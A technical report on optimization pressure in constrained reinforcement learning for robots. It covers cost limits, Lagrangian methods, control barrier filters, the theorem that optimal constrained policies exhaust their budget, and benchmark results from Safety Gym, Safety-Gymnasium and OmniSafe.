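# Optimization pressure and safety constraints in learned robot policies

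## Robot policies, safety constraints and the meaning of a boundary

A robot policy is a function that turns what a robot senses, such as distances, wheel speeds and camera images, into motor commands many times a second. Engineers can write this function by hand, but increasingly they have a computer learn it by searching for the behavior that scores highest on a measure the engineers supply. That behavior may damage the robot or hurt someone, so designers add safety constraints, which forbid some behavior or limit how much of it is allowed. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots with learned components, describes safety as keeping risks within stated limits during learning and operation. The search for high scores pushes against the limits people wrote down, which may differ from the ones they had in mind.

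### Reward, cost and the limit

Most of the policies in this report are trained by reinforcement learning, which is large-scale trial and error. At each time step, the policy receives the robot's state and selects an action. The robot, usually a simulated one, moves, and a formula computes a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

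Take a small wheeled robot that has to cross a room to reach a shelf. In the middle of the floor a painted circle, one metre in radius, marks a hazard zone, because an open hatch half a metre in radius lies at its centre. Researchers study simulated versions of this problem all the time. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, released a suite of them, and the Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page of its documentation sets out one in which a robot must reach a target on a floor with eight hazard circles. The reward at each step is

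$$r_t = (D_{\text{last}} - D_{\text{now}})\,\beta$$

where $D$ is the distance to the target and $\beta$ a scale factor. The robot earns reward for getting closer, loses it for moving away, and collects a bonus on arrival, after which a new target appears. A run, or episode, lasts 1,000 steps. Nothing in this formula concerns the hazards, and a detour around a circle uses up steps that could have gone toward the next target.

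The layout changes from run to run and policies often choose actions partly at random, so a single run doesn't reliably show how good a policy is. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected total reward, which is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. This is usually written $J_r(\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the policy.

Safety enters as a second number. A cost function assigns a cost to each unsafe step, as its designer defined unsafe, and $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the field standardize on keeping the two apart. In their benchmark, Safety Gym, a step costs 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The designer then picks a cost limit $d$, and the problem becomes

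$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.)

Suppose each step with the robot's centre inside the painted circle has a cost of 1, and the limit $d$ is 25. A policy can meet the limit by spending 25 steps in the circle on every run, or by staying well clear on nine runs in ten and spending 250 steps inside on the tenth. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) call such a limit soft because some runs may exceed it as long as the average does not.

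How the costs are added up also matters. Ray and colleagues used plain sums in their experiments, whereas many theoretical papers multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that later steps count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a step inside the circle halfway through a 1,000-step run adds less than 0.007 to the total. The same $d$ then mostly limits time spent inside the circle early in the run.

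Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and that the designer's chosen limit $d$ marks this point. If so, nobody should object when a policy's cost reaches $d$. This interpretation seems strained when a designer sets $d$ as a ceiling for bad days and expects the cost to stay far below it in ordinary operation, though the mathematics is the same in both cases.

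### Penalty, constraint and filter

A designer who wants the robot to keep out of the circle has three common ways to write that down.

The oldest method subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward as a penalty and trains the policy on the result. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announcement gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly, even after the fines. If the fine is too severe, Ray and colleagues add, the agent may fail to learn anything. The designer also has no formula for predicting what level of safety a given fine will produce.

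With a constraint, the designer sets a limit on unsafe behavior and the algorithm sets the penalty for it. One family of methods uses a Lagrange multiplier as the penalty per unit of unsafe behavior, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it while the policy does not. The penalty can fluctuate considerably during training. In HASARD, a benchmark of game-like 3D worlds, an agent trained with an adjustable penalty first found a high-reward but unsafe strategy, then stopped moving altogether to avoid penalties, and only later learned useful behavior within the limit.

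Penalties and constraints are more similar than they look. Once the penalty weight has settled at some value $\lambda^*$, the policy is maximizing $r - \lambda^* c$, as the rewritten form of the problem in Liu and colleagues shows. A constrained policy is therefore in effect a penalized one whose penalty weight an algorithm tuned to hit a target. Under either scheme, any harm that $c$ leaves out goes unpenalized, however large $\lambda^*$ becomes.

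A safety filter works differently. It leaves the reward alone and sits between the policy and the motors. In the version that *FAITH* (2026) describes, the filter takes the action the policy proposes and substitutes the nearest action that passes a safety test:

$$\min_{a}\; \lVert a - a_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad B(s,a) \le 0$$

Here $B$ is the test, which depends on the state $s$ and the action $a$. If the proposed action already passes, the filter leaves it unchanged. The test applies at every step, so nine safe runs cannot offset an unsafe one. *FAITH* points out that the formula has no solution when no available action passes, so it does not select the least harmful one.

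Many filters get their test from a control barrier function (CBF). This is a function $h$ of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the condition in one line:

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes when the robot is in state $x$ and receives command $u$. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases from there. Let $h$ be the distance to the painted circle in metres, and let $\alpha(h)$ be the same number in metres per second. Two metres from the circle, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s. At half a metre it may approach at up to 0.5 m/s, and at the line it may move along the circle or away from it, but not inward. If the controller satisfies the condition throughout the safe region, the robot never leaves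 that region, given some smoothness assumptions and a correct model of how the robot moves.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a step-by-step version for robots that update their commands at intervals, $h_{\text{next}} \ge \rho\, h_{\text{now}}$ with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. At $\rho = 0.9$, the robot may give up to a tenth of its remaining distance at each step. *From Words to Safety* (2025) applies a similar rule to robot navigation, with the intention that the robot can pursue its task freely deep inside the safe region but loses no more margin near the edge. Neither form of the condition requires the robot to keep any particular distance from the boundary, since a robot that stays at $h = 0$ satisfies both.

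Distance alone works as $h$ only if the robot can change its velocity instantly, which real robots cannot do. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car on a race track with a top speed of 1.5 m/s and a maximum acceleration or braking of 1 m/s². Braking in a straight line from top speed takes that car about 1.1 metres. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state the designer permits, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which some sequence of commands keeps the car in permitted states forever. The safe set they compute shrinks inward from the track edge as speed rises, so a fast car can be in a permitted state on the track and still be unable to avoid leaving it.

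### Four meanings of "boundary"

The phrase "at the boundary" is very common in papers on this subject. "Boundary" has at least four meanings, and the wheeled robot can be at any one of these boundaries while far from the others.

The budget boundary is the set of policies whose expected cost exactly equals the limit, $J_c(\pi) = d$. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the active constraint set and proves that, when the limit rules out every policy that would be best without it, the best permitted policy lies on this boundary. The budget boundary does not correspond to any place on the floor. A policy that keeps clear of the painted circle in nine runs out of ten and spends 250 steps inside it in the other is exactly on the budget boundary, even though someone watching an ordinary run would see the robot stay well away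 from the circle.

The state boundary is a place, such as the rim of the circle or, in other machines, the end stop of a joint. If the robot's centre follows the rim one centimetre outside the line, the robot is practically on the state boundary for that whole stretch, yet it incurs zero cost and uses none of its allowance of 25. Some tasks are designed so that the best path lies along the state boundary. In the Circle task of Ji and colleagues, the robot earns reward by moving along a circle, walls that it may not cross cut off part of the circle, and the optimal path runs along the walls.

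Another boundary, set by what the cost function measures, separates outcomes that change the cost from outcomes that don't. In the source code of OmniSafe (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, the cost rule for hazards measures the distance from the robot's position, a single point, to the centre of the hazard, and returns 1 if that distance is at most 0.2. The calculation leaves out the robot's body and wheels. If the robot in the painted room extends 20 centimetres from its centre, then on its path one centimetre outside the line, 19 centimetres of it hang over the zone at no cost. The vase on the floor in the first constrained level of the *Goal* task is a clearer example. The Safety-Gymnasium documentation lists it with no constraint attached, so a robot that is nowhere near a hazard circle can knock it over at zero cost.

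How the cost varies within the measured region can also matter. Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* page defines the hazard cost as proportional to how far the robot has intruded past the rim, so a robot skimming just inside the rim incurs almost no cost. Safety Gym assigns a flat cost of 1 per step anywhere in the circle, so a robot that has entered has no cost-related reason to stay near the edge.

The last boundary is the point at which the hardware or a person is actually harmed. For the painted circle, this is the lip of the hatch. When the robot's centre is one centimetre outside the line, its near side is still 31 centimetres from the drop, and that distance is its safety margin. The benchmarks have no equivalent of the hatch, because their hazards are non-physical circles that a robot can drive through unharmed. Harm can also occur far from the paint. For example, a robot that reverses hard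 every half second to hold a fast line around the zone may burn out a motor three metres away while the cost function still returns zero.

### When the simulator is wrong

Policies usually learn in simulation, because a crash there damages nothing. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how the simulator and the physical robot respond to the same actions. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes this gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a particular policy's expected reward in simulation and in reality. Even with a crude simulator, a policy can have a small performance gap if it is robust to the simulator's errors.

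The same subtraction works for cost. If the limit is 25, a policy with a simulated cost of 25 will break it on the real floor if the real cost is even slightly higher, while a policy with a simulated cost of 10 has room for error. So if training drives policies to the budget boundary, it also removes the margin that might have absorbed the simulator's errors.

Simulators have many such inaccuracies. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear, heat and battery behavior among the things simulators often simplify or leave out. A battery's voltage drops under load, which lowers the motors' maximum torque. This matters most for a robot working at the limit of its performance. They also warn that a policy can do well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies, and that moving such a policy to hardware can endanger the robot and the people around it. An overshoot into the circle may therefore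 occur simply because the simulated wheels gripped better than the real ones do.

### Three claims and their evidence

Discussions of optimization pressure tend to conflate three claims: that optimizers use everything a constraint allows, that they exploit unmodeled gaps, and that they work against constraints. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

The claim that optimizers use the whole allowance concerns the budget boundary, and it is the easiest to test. After training, one can compare $J_c$ with $d$, then change $d$ and see whether $J_c$ follows. The choice of algorithm can confound this test, however. The method of Fan and colleagues includes a term that pushes the cost up toward the limit whenever the policy falls below it, so its close tracking of the limit cannot show that maximizing reward alone would have the same effect. They report that standard gradient-based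 methods often settle below the limit.

Showing that a policy exploits an unmodeled gap, a harmful outcome that the cost function does not register, requires measuring the harm by other means, such as counting broken vases or logging motor temperature. It also requires a baseline, because a robot that hits the vase about as often as it would by driving blindly is indifferent to the vase and is not exploiting the gap. Exploitation would mean that hitting the vase brings in reward, or that collisions become more frequent as training goes on or as the counted hazards are penalized more heavily. Ray and colleagues address the criticism that errors in cost functions will produce unsafe agents, so that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. They reply that cost functions can be learned from human data, and that a rule against striking people should carry over from task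 to task. This is a fair reply for harms that people recognize and label, but it is weaker for harms they may not notice, such as an overheating motor.

The claim that policies work against their constraints is much stronger. Alignment researchers have it in mind when they argue that an optimizer barred from one strategy will move to the nearest one the prohibition missed. This claim concerns how the behavior arises. The robot with 19 centimetres of its body over the line would behave the same way whether training never penalized the overhang or the policy represents the cost rule as an obstacle and works around it, so cost curves and vase counts cannot distinguish the two explanations. A better test would change the rule, say by measuring from the front bumper instead of the centre, inform the policy of the change, and check whether its behavior shifts to the new loophole without further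 training. If the shift takes another million simulated runs, the training algorithm found the loophole, and the policy need not represent the constraint at all.

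## Why the best policy under a constraint uses the whole allowance

The claim that optimizers use everything a constraint allows rests on a theorem about the best possible policy, which Fan and colleagues prove for problems with finitely many states and actions. If at least one policy meets the cost limit $d$, but every policy with the highest possible reward breaks it, then every policy that earns the most reward within the limit has an expected cost of exactly $d$. The underlying ideas go back to Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook on constrained decision processes.

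### Two routes to the shelf

Suppose the wheeled robot has two routes across the room, and the cost limit is 25. Route A cuts through the painted circle and has a reward of 10 and a cost of 40. Route B goes mostly around the circle and has a reward of 6 and a cost of 10. A robot that always takes A exceeds the limit, while one that always takes B stays 15 units below it.

The limit applies to the average over runs, though, so the robot can also pick its route at random at the start of each run. If it takes A with probability $p$, then

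$$J_r = 6 + 4p, \qquad J_c = 10 + 30p$$

Reward rises with $p$, and the cost reaches the limit of 25 at $p = 1/2$. The best permitted policy therefore takes each route half the time and earns a reward of 8. Taking route A less often would keep the cost below the limit but earn less reward.

If the designer raises the limit by one unit, to 26, the robot can take A slightly more often, with $p = 16/30$, and its reward goes up by 4/30, or about 0.13.

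### The proof

The general proof does the same thing with arbitrary policies. It needs a way to mix two policies so that reward and cost both come out as weighted averages. Averaging the motor commands won't work, since the average of steering left around the hatch and steering right around it is driving into it. Fan and colleagues instead average the policies' occupancy measures. An occupancy measure is a table of how much of its time the robot spends in each state $s$ taking each action $a$:

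$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to 1. Expected reward follows directly from the table:

$$J_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

The same formula with $c$ in place of $r$ gives the expected cost. The expected reward and expected cost are both linear in the table, so averaging two tables averages their rewards and their costs.

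The set of these tables is also convex, which means that the weighted average of any two tables is the table of some policy. One such policy tosses a weighted coin at the start of a run to choose one of the two original policies, then follows it to the end. That robot has to remember the toss, but a memoryless policy can produce the same table. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows how to build one. In each state, the robot picks each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the state's total in the averaged table.

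Now suppose the best permitted policy $\pi^*$ left some budget unused, so that $J_c(\pi^*) < d$. Take a policy $\pi_r$ that earns the most reward when there is no limit. By assumption its cost is above $d$. Its reward must also be strictly higher than that of $\pi^*$, because otherwise $\pi^*$ would earn the highest possible reward while meeting the limit, and the theorem assumes that no policy does. Mix the two tables, with weight $p$ on $\pi_r$. The mixture earns more than $\pi^*$ for any positive $p$, and it stays within the limit as long as

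$$p \le \frac{d - J_c(\pi^*)}{J_c(\pi_r) - J_c(\pi^*)}$$

The right side is greater than zero, so some positive $p$ satisfies the inequality. With that $p$, the mixture stays within the limit and beats the policy assumed to be best, which is a contradiction. In the two-route example, starting from route B, the bound on $p$ is 15/30, or one half, as before.

The result follows from averages, so it holds even if the policy doesn't represent the limit or treat it as an obstacle. If there are several limits, the same mixing argument shows only that the best policy reaches at least one of them. A robot with limits on both collisions and motor torque may reach one and stay well below the other.

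### The price of a unit of budget

The figure of 4/30 is the Lagrange multiplier for this problem, $\lambda^*$. If training subtracts 4/30 from the robot's reward for each unit of cost, the routes tie, with $10 - 40 \times 4/30 \approx 4.67$ for route A and $6 - 10 \times 4/30 \approx 4.67$ for route B. Any smaller penalty makes A better, and any larger one makes B better.

This tie complicates the equivalence between constraints and penalties. At the right penalty, always taking A, always taking B, and the half-and-half mixture are all optimal. The blog post makes the general point that the optimal multiplier alone doesn't determine the optimal policy when that policy has to randomize. A designer who fixes the penalty by hand in the two-route example will get a cost of 10 or 40, and will get 25 only by luck.

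Algorithms that adjust the multiplier during training run into the same tie. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* page gives the usual rule, with $\eta_\lambda$ as the step size:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(\lambda_k + \eta_\lambda (J_c - d),\ 0\big)$$

If the robot relearns its best route after every multiplier update, it alternates between A and B. While it takes A, its cost is 15 over the limit and the multiplier rises. Once the multiplier passes 4/30, the robot switches to B, its cost drops to 15 under the limit, and the multiplier falls again. The cost averages 25 over training, although no single policy has a cost of 25. Neural-network policies change more gradually, but *CSPO* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which standard multiplier updates may overshoot the limit and oscillate around it.

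At the optimum, the multiplier and the unused budget satisfy a condition called complementary slackness:

$$\lambda^*\,\big(J_c(\pi^*) - d\big) = 0$$

The constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much a slightly higher limit would raise the best achievable reward, can be positive only if the best policy uses the whole allowance. With a limit of 60, for example, the robot would always take A, leave 20 units unused and gain nothing from a higher limit, so the multiplier would be zero. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2024) proves a version of this in terms of rewards. The optimal policy in effect maximizes a modified reward, and only constraints that hold with equality modify it.

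The reward gained from each extra unit of budget also falls, or at least never rises, as the budget grows. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses the same mixing argument to prove that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the budget, including for continuous states and actions. Suppose the robot may also stand still, which earns no reward and uses none of the budget. Each of the first 10 units of budget then adds 0.6 to the reward, each unit from 10 to 40 adds 0.13, and anything beyond 40 adds nothing.

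The reward gained per unit of extra allowed cost can be estimated for real benchmark tasks. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) traces the curve of reward against cost on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using policies trained at 25 different fixed penalties. It also reports results for policies trained with adjustable multipliers. On SafetyPointGoal1, a version of the *Goal* task, raising the cost limit from 10 to 25 increased the total reward from about 7 to about 23 under the update rule above. That is roughly one extra unit of reward per unit of allowed cost, so using the allowance on this task is well worthwhile.

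### Where the premises fail

The theorem assumes that the limit rules out every policy that would be best without it, which a generous limit may not do. Even a limit that does rule them out can barely matter in practice, as seems to be the case on SafetyPointCircle1. With a limit of 25 on that task, Spoor and colleagues got a reward of 45.2 at a cost of 4.8 from a well-chosen fixed penalty. With one of the adjustable multipliers, the reward was 46.1 and the cost was 23.4, most of the allowance. The difference in reward is well within the variation between runs.

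The theorem also assumes that the designer can choose among all policies, including ones that randomize. If the robot in the two-route example must behave the same way on every run, its only permitted option is B, which leaves 15 units of the allowance unused. The blog post gives a small example in which ruling out randomness reduces performance by the full difference between the best policy and the worst.

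This is probably less of a problem in practice, because very little randomness is needed. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a result that, for a broad class of these problems, a single random choice at the start is enough, and with one limit that choice is between two deterministic policies. The randomness can also come from the environment. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2018) shows that a deterministic optimal policy exists when no single starting state or next state has positive probability. For example, a robot that starts at a random point in the room can take A if it starts to the left of some line and B if it starts to the right, with the line placed so that the average cost equals 25. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves,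 under a similar assumption, that the constrained problem and its multiplier form still have the same optimal value when only deterministic policies are allowed.

Neural networks are a more serious difficulty because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their occupancy measures. Fan and colleagues say that the theorem carries over only when the network can represent optimal or nearly optimal policies. If some setting of the parameters reaches the exact constrained optimum, every best setting lies on the budget boundary. Without that condition, they do not claim that the best permitted network uses its whole budget.

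Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can imitate every policy to within an error $\epsilon$, the loss in the optimal value of the multiplier problem is at most a constant times $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 100 times $\epsilon$ before the constant, so $\epsilon$ has to be small. They concede that the networks people use often can't imitate every policy, since they generally output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. Such a network would struggle if the best policy, facing the hatch head-on, went left half the time and right half the time, because the mean of those two actions is straight ahead.

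Even when a network could represent the optimal policy, training may not find it. *OmniPiano* (2026), a set of tasks in which simulated robot hands play the piano, limits the power the actuators use. Loosening this limit cannot worsen the best achievable performance, because every policy that was allowed before is still allowed. Yet with a training algorithm called CUP, the loosest of four limits produced the lowest average accuracy at the end of training. With only three runs per limit, each of 5 million steps, this is weak evidence about CUP, but it is a clear case of trained policies failing to behave like optimal ones.

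*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) suggests that a neural network policy that reaches the limit too early can get stuck at a solution that meets the constraint but earns little reward. How the algorithm approaches the limit doesn't matter when a designer can solve directly for the best occupancy measure. The paper's algorithm therefore keeps the neural network policy inside the limit early in training and lets it approach gradually.

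A cost equal to the limit therefore doesn't show that a policy is good. In *HASARD* (2025), PPO-Lagrangian, a common algorithm that adjusts a multiplier during training, kept its cost close to the limit but often earned the lowest reward of the methods compared.

### A method that steers toward the limit

An ordinary constraint is one-sided, in that a policy with a cost of 5 and a policy with a cost of 25 both satisfy a limit of 25. Fan and colleagues work out when moving from the lower cost toward the higher one pays. Let $g_r$ be the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises reward fastest, and $g_c$ the corresponding direction for cost. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, a small step that spends budget also raises reward, at a rate of about

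$$\frac{\langle g_r, g_c\rangle}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}$$

per unit of cost. This is a local version of the price in the two-route example. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, spending budget lowers reward. A robot that blunders into the circle because it steers badly could be in this position, since better steering would improve both numbers at once.

Their method, boundary-seeking policy gradient, changes the parameters at each step in the direction

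$$g_{\text{up}} = g_r^{\perp} - \eta\,\hat\delta\,\frac{g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert + \varepsilon}$$

Here $g_r^{\perp}$ is $g_r$ with its component along $g_c$ removed. Moving in this direction raises reward and leaves cost roughly unchanged. The other term depends on $\hat\delta$, the estimated difference between the policy's cost and the limit. This term lowers the cost when the policy is over the limit and raises it when the policy is under. The constant $\eta$ sets the strength of this correction, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

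The whole update is equivalent to following the gradient of $J_r - \lambda_t J_c$ with the multiplier

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\langle g_r, g_c\rangle}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2} + \frac{\eta\,\hat\delta}{\lVert g_c\rVert + \varepsilon}$$

An ordinary multiplier cannot fall below zero, where training ignores cost. This one can go negative when the policy is far below the limit, and training then rewards the policy for unsafe steps.

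Fan and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and some regularity conditions, the cost converges to $d$ from either side. They do not assume that the best policy uses the whole budget. Suppose the limit is 60 and the robot can always add cost by loitering in the circle. Route A is still the best policy, at a cost of 40, but if the regularity conditions hold, the idealized method would push the cost up toward 60 and lose reward. Designers should therefore check that the limit is active before using this method. The proof doesn't cover the version Fan and colleagues run in practice, which uses noisy estimates and rescaled gradients.

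They tested that version on SafetyPointGoal1 against two other algorithms. *CRPO* (2020) takes steps that raise reward while the estimated cost is within a small tolerance of the limit, and steps that reduce cost otherwise. ESPO chooses its direction based on how the reward and cost gradients relate to each other. The new method earned the highest reward and kept its cost near the limit, while both baselines settled well below it. This is only one task, and Fan and colleagues caution against inferring a general ranking from it. The task also favors methods that use the whole budget, since Spoor and colleagues found that extra budget raises reward substantially there.

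So only some standard optimizers reach the budget boundary, even on a task where doing so increases reward. On the same task, Spoor and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian ended at a cost of 25.5 under a limit of 25. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that the same algorithm had costs between 18.5 and 20.8 on six tasks with a limit of 20. By contrast, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) found that constrained policy optimization, another standard algorithm, averaged a cost of 19 under a limit of 25 and earned very little reward.

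The PPO-Lagrangian results are better evidence of optimization pressure than the results from boundary-seeking methods. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier cannot go below zero, so the algorithm never rewards a policy for incurring cost. When its policies' cost rises to the limit, the likely cause is the pursuit of reward.

### Is unused budget a defect?

Fan and colleagues use distance from the limit as their main diagnostic and count a smaller distance as better. With a limit of 25, a policy with a cost of 10 and a policy with a cost of 40 both score 15. That is reasonable for measuring how closely an algorithm tracks a target, but it would be a strange way to measure safety. They also describe the baselines' unused allowance as conservatism that their method reduces. *SB-TRPO* (2025) likewise presents over-conservatism as a fault in earlier methods, but it is more cautious about generous limits.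 It reports that when the baselines had a higher limit of 15, their policies on the easier tasks used the extra allowance, became significantly less safe and earned little more reward.

Unused allowance is wasted reward if $d$ is a saturation point, as Ray and colleagues propose, but a safety margin if $d$ is a ceiling meant to hold even in bad conditions. The multiplier gives the rate at which reward falls as that margin grows. In the two-route example, holding the cost at 15 instead of 25 gives up about 1.3 of the 8 units of reward. On SafetyPointCircle1, a margin of about 20 units appears to sacrifice almost no reward, and an algorithm that uses it up makes the robot less safe for no real benefit.

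### Full budgets and distance from hazards

The theorem fixes the policy's expected cost but not how cost varies from run to run. In the two-route example, half the runs have a cost of 10 and half have a cost of 40, so the average is 25 even though no single run has that cost. A designer who finds a cost of 40 unacceptable needs a limit on something other than the average.

A small experiment by Paternain and colleagues shows more clearly that the budget is different from physical distance. Their agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal and could use either of two bridges. The shorter route crossed a bridge that the designers had labeled unsafe. They required the agent to avoid that bridge with 99% probability, and it learned to take the longer route over the safe one. An agent that used the full 1% allowance would cross the unsafe bridge in one run out of a hundred and take the longer route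 in the rest.

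## What Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe results show

The theorem describes the best possible policy, so experiments are needed to show whether trained policies also incur as much cost as the limit allows. Most of the published evidence comes from one family of simulated tasks, usually with a cost limit of 25.

### The benchmarks

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 with three robots and three tasks. Point is a simple robot with two controls, Car has wheels, and Doggo has four legs and 12 joints. Besides Goal, the tasks are Push, in which the robot moves a box to a target, and Button, in which it presses the highlighted button among several. Each task has levels that differ in the number and type of hazards. PointGoal1, for example, is the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1. The suite is now mostly of historical interest because the simulator interface and machine-learning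 framework it depends on are no longer supported.

Ji and colleagues built Safety-Gymnasium as the successor to Safety Gym. They kept the old robots and tasks and added two robots, the Circle task, and a set of velocity tasks in which simulated animals and humanoids run as fast as they can under a speed limit. Besides hazard circles, the environments can contain pillars, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. One task with a robotic hand assigns a cost whenever a finger joint bends more than 10 degrees in either direction, although the joint can physically reach 20. On the velocity tasks, each step above the speed limit has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page. Other groups have also extended Safety Gym, as in *GUARD* (2023).

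If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a cost limit of 25 lets a robot spend 2.5% of a 1,000-step run doing something unsafe. This limit is a convention that researchers still use. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey set the limit at 25 in their 2025 paper *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and took their baseline algorithms from OmniSafe.

Two software libraries supply most of the published numbers. Ji and colleagues released SafePO, with 16 algorithms, alongside Safety-Gymnasium. Much of the same group maintains OmniSafe, and Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OmniSafe*, list several dozen algorithms for it, including some that learn from recorded data or from a learned model of the world. Both libraries run the five algorithms that matter here:

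- PPO (proximal policy optimization) improves the policy in small steps and ignores cost, so it serves as the unconstrained baseline.
- PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with an adjustable multiplier on cost.
- CPO (constrained policy optimization) chooses each step by solving a small optimization problem that includes an estimate of the cost.
- PCPO (projection-based constrained policy optimization) first takes a step that raises reward, then moves to the nearest policy that it estimates to be within the limit.
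- PID-Lagrangian is PPO-Lagrangian with a more responsive rule for the multiplier.

### Final cost beside the limit

The table gives the average cost of the trained policies on ten tasks that both sources cover. The first number in each cell comes from OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* page, where each policy trained for 10 million steps, and the second comes from Ji and colleagues. The cost limit is 25 throughout.

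| Task | PPO (no limit) | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PCPO | PID-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 56 / 48 | 26 / 38 | 29 / 27 | 23 / 20 | 26 / 26 |
| PointButton1 | 152 / 151 | 21 / 33 | 40 / 40 | 49 / 55 | 29 / 21 |
| CarGoal1 | 58 / 59 | 22 / 10 | 43 / 41 | 38 / 35 | 31 / 62 |
| CarButton1 | 374 / 399 | 56 / 12 | 38 / 44 | 41 / 48 | 15 / 10 |
| Ant velocity | 958 / 944 | 12 / 5 | 14 / 14 | 10 / 10 | 14 / 10 |
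| HalfCheetah velocity | 919 / 933 | 3 / 0 | 5 / 6 | 19 / 16 | 8 / 1 |
| Hopper velocity | 550 / 543 | 14 / 22 | 13 / 12 | 15 / 13 | 9 / 11 |
| Humanoid velocity | 960 / 960 | 6 / 19 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| Swimmer velocity | 165 / 171 | 28 / 28 | 18 / 20 | 17 / 17 | 19 / 23 |
| Walker2d velocity | 903 / 900 | 13 / 5 | 22 / 20 | 19 / 18 | 14 / 9 |

OmniSafe reports results on 14 tasks, and the main comparison in Ji and colleagues covers 26, which makes 40 results for each algorithm (counting the ten tasks above twice). If a final cost from 20 to 30 counts as near the limit, the results divide as follows.

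| Algorithm | Well below (under 20) | Near (20 to 30) | Above (over 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no limit) | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| CPO | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| PCPO | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 20 | 8 | 12 |

Only 29 of the 160 constrained results (about 18%) are near the limit. Almost half are well below it, and a third are above it. The exact counts depend on the band chosen (one CPO result, at 19.9, falls just outside it), but results near the limit would not be typical under any reasonable band.

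PointGoal1 is the only task in OmniSafe's results on which all four constrained algorithms finish near the limit. It is also the task on which Fan and colleagues tested their boundary-seeking method, and one of the tasks on which Spoor and colleagues measured the value of extra budget. Looking at PointGoal1 alone would give a misleading picture of how closely trained policies track their limits.

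Final cost also depends heavily on the implementation. PPO-Lagrangian finished CarButton1 at a cost of 56 in OmniSafe and 12 in SafePO, although overlapping teams wrote both. Ji and colleagues also compared SafePO with two older libraries. SafePO's CPO finished PointGoal1 at 1.1 times the cost limit, while the older versions finished at about twice the limit. For PPO-Lagrangian, SafePO did worse, finishing at 1.5 times the limit compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's original code. Differences this large between versions of one algorithm make it hard to attribute any single final cost to optimization pressure.

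Most results above the cost limit probably come from policies that failed to learn the task rather than policies pushing against their constraint. Of the 21 constrained results with a cost above 30 in OmniSafe's table, 15 earned less than a tenth of the reward that PPO earned on the same task. PPO-Lagrangian's policy on CarButton1, for example, had a cost of 56 and a reward of 0.33, against 17.5 for PPO. CPO on CarGoal1 is a better candidate for real pressure, because it exceeded the limit with a cost of 43 and still earned about three quarters of PPO's reward.

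Some of the results near the cost limit have the same problem. On PointButton2, PID-Lagrangian finished with a cost of 29 but a reward of only 0.42, compared with PPO's reward of 26.

### Why the speed-limited robots leave budget unused

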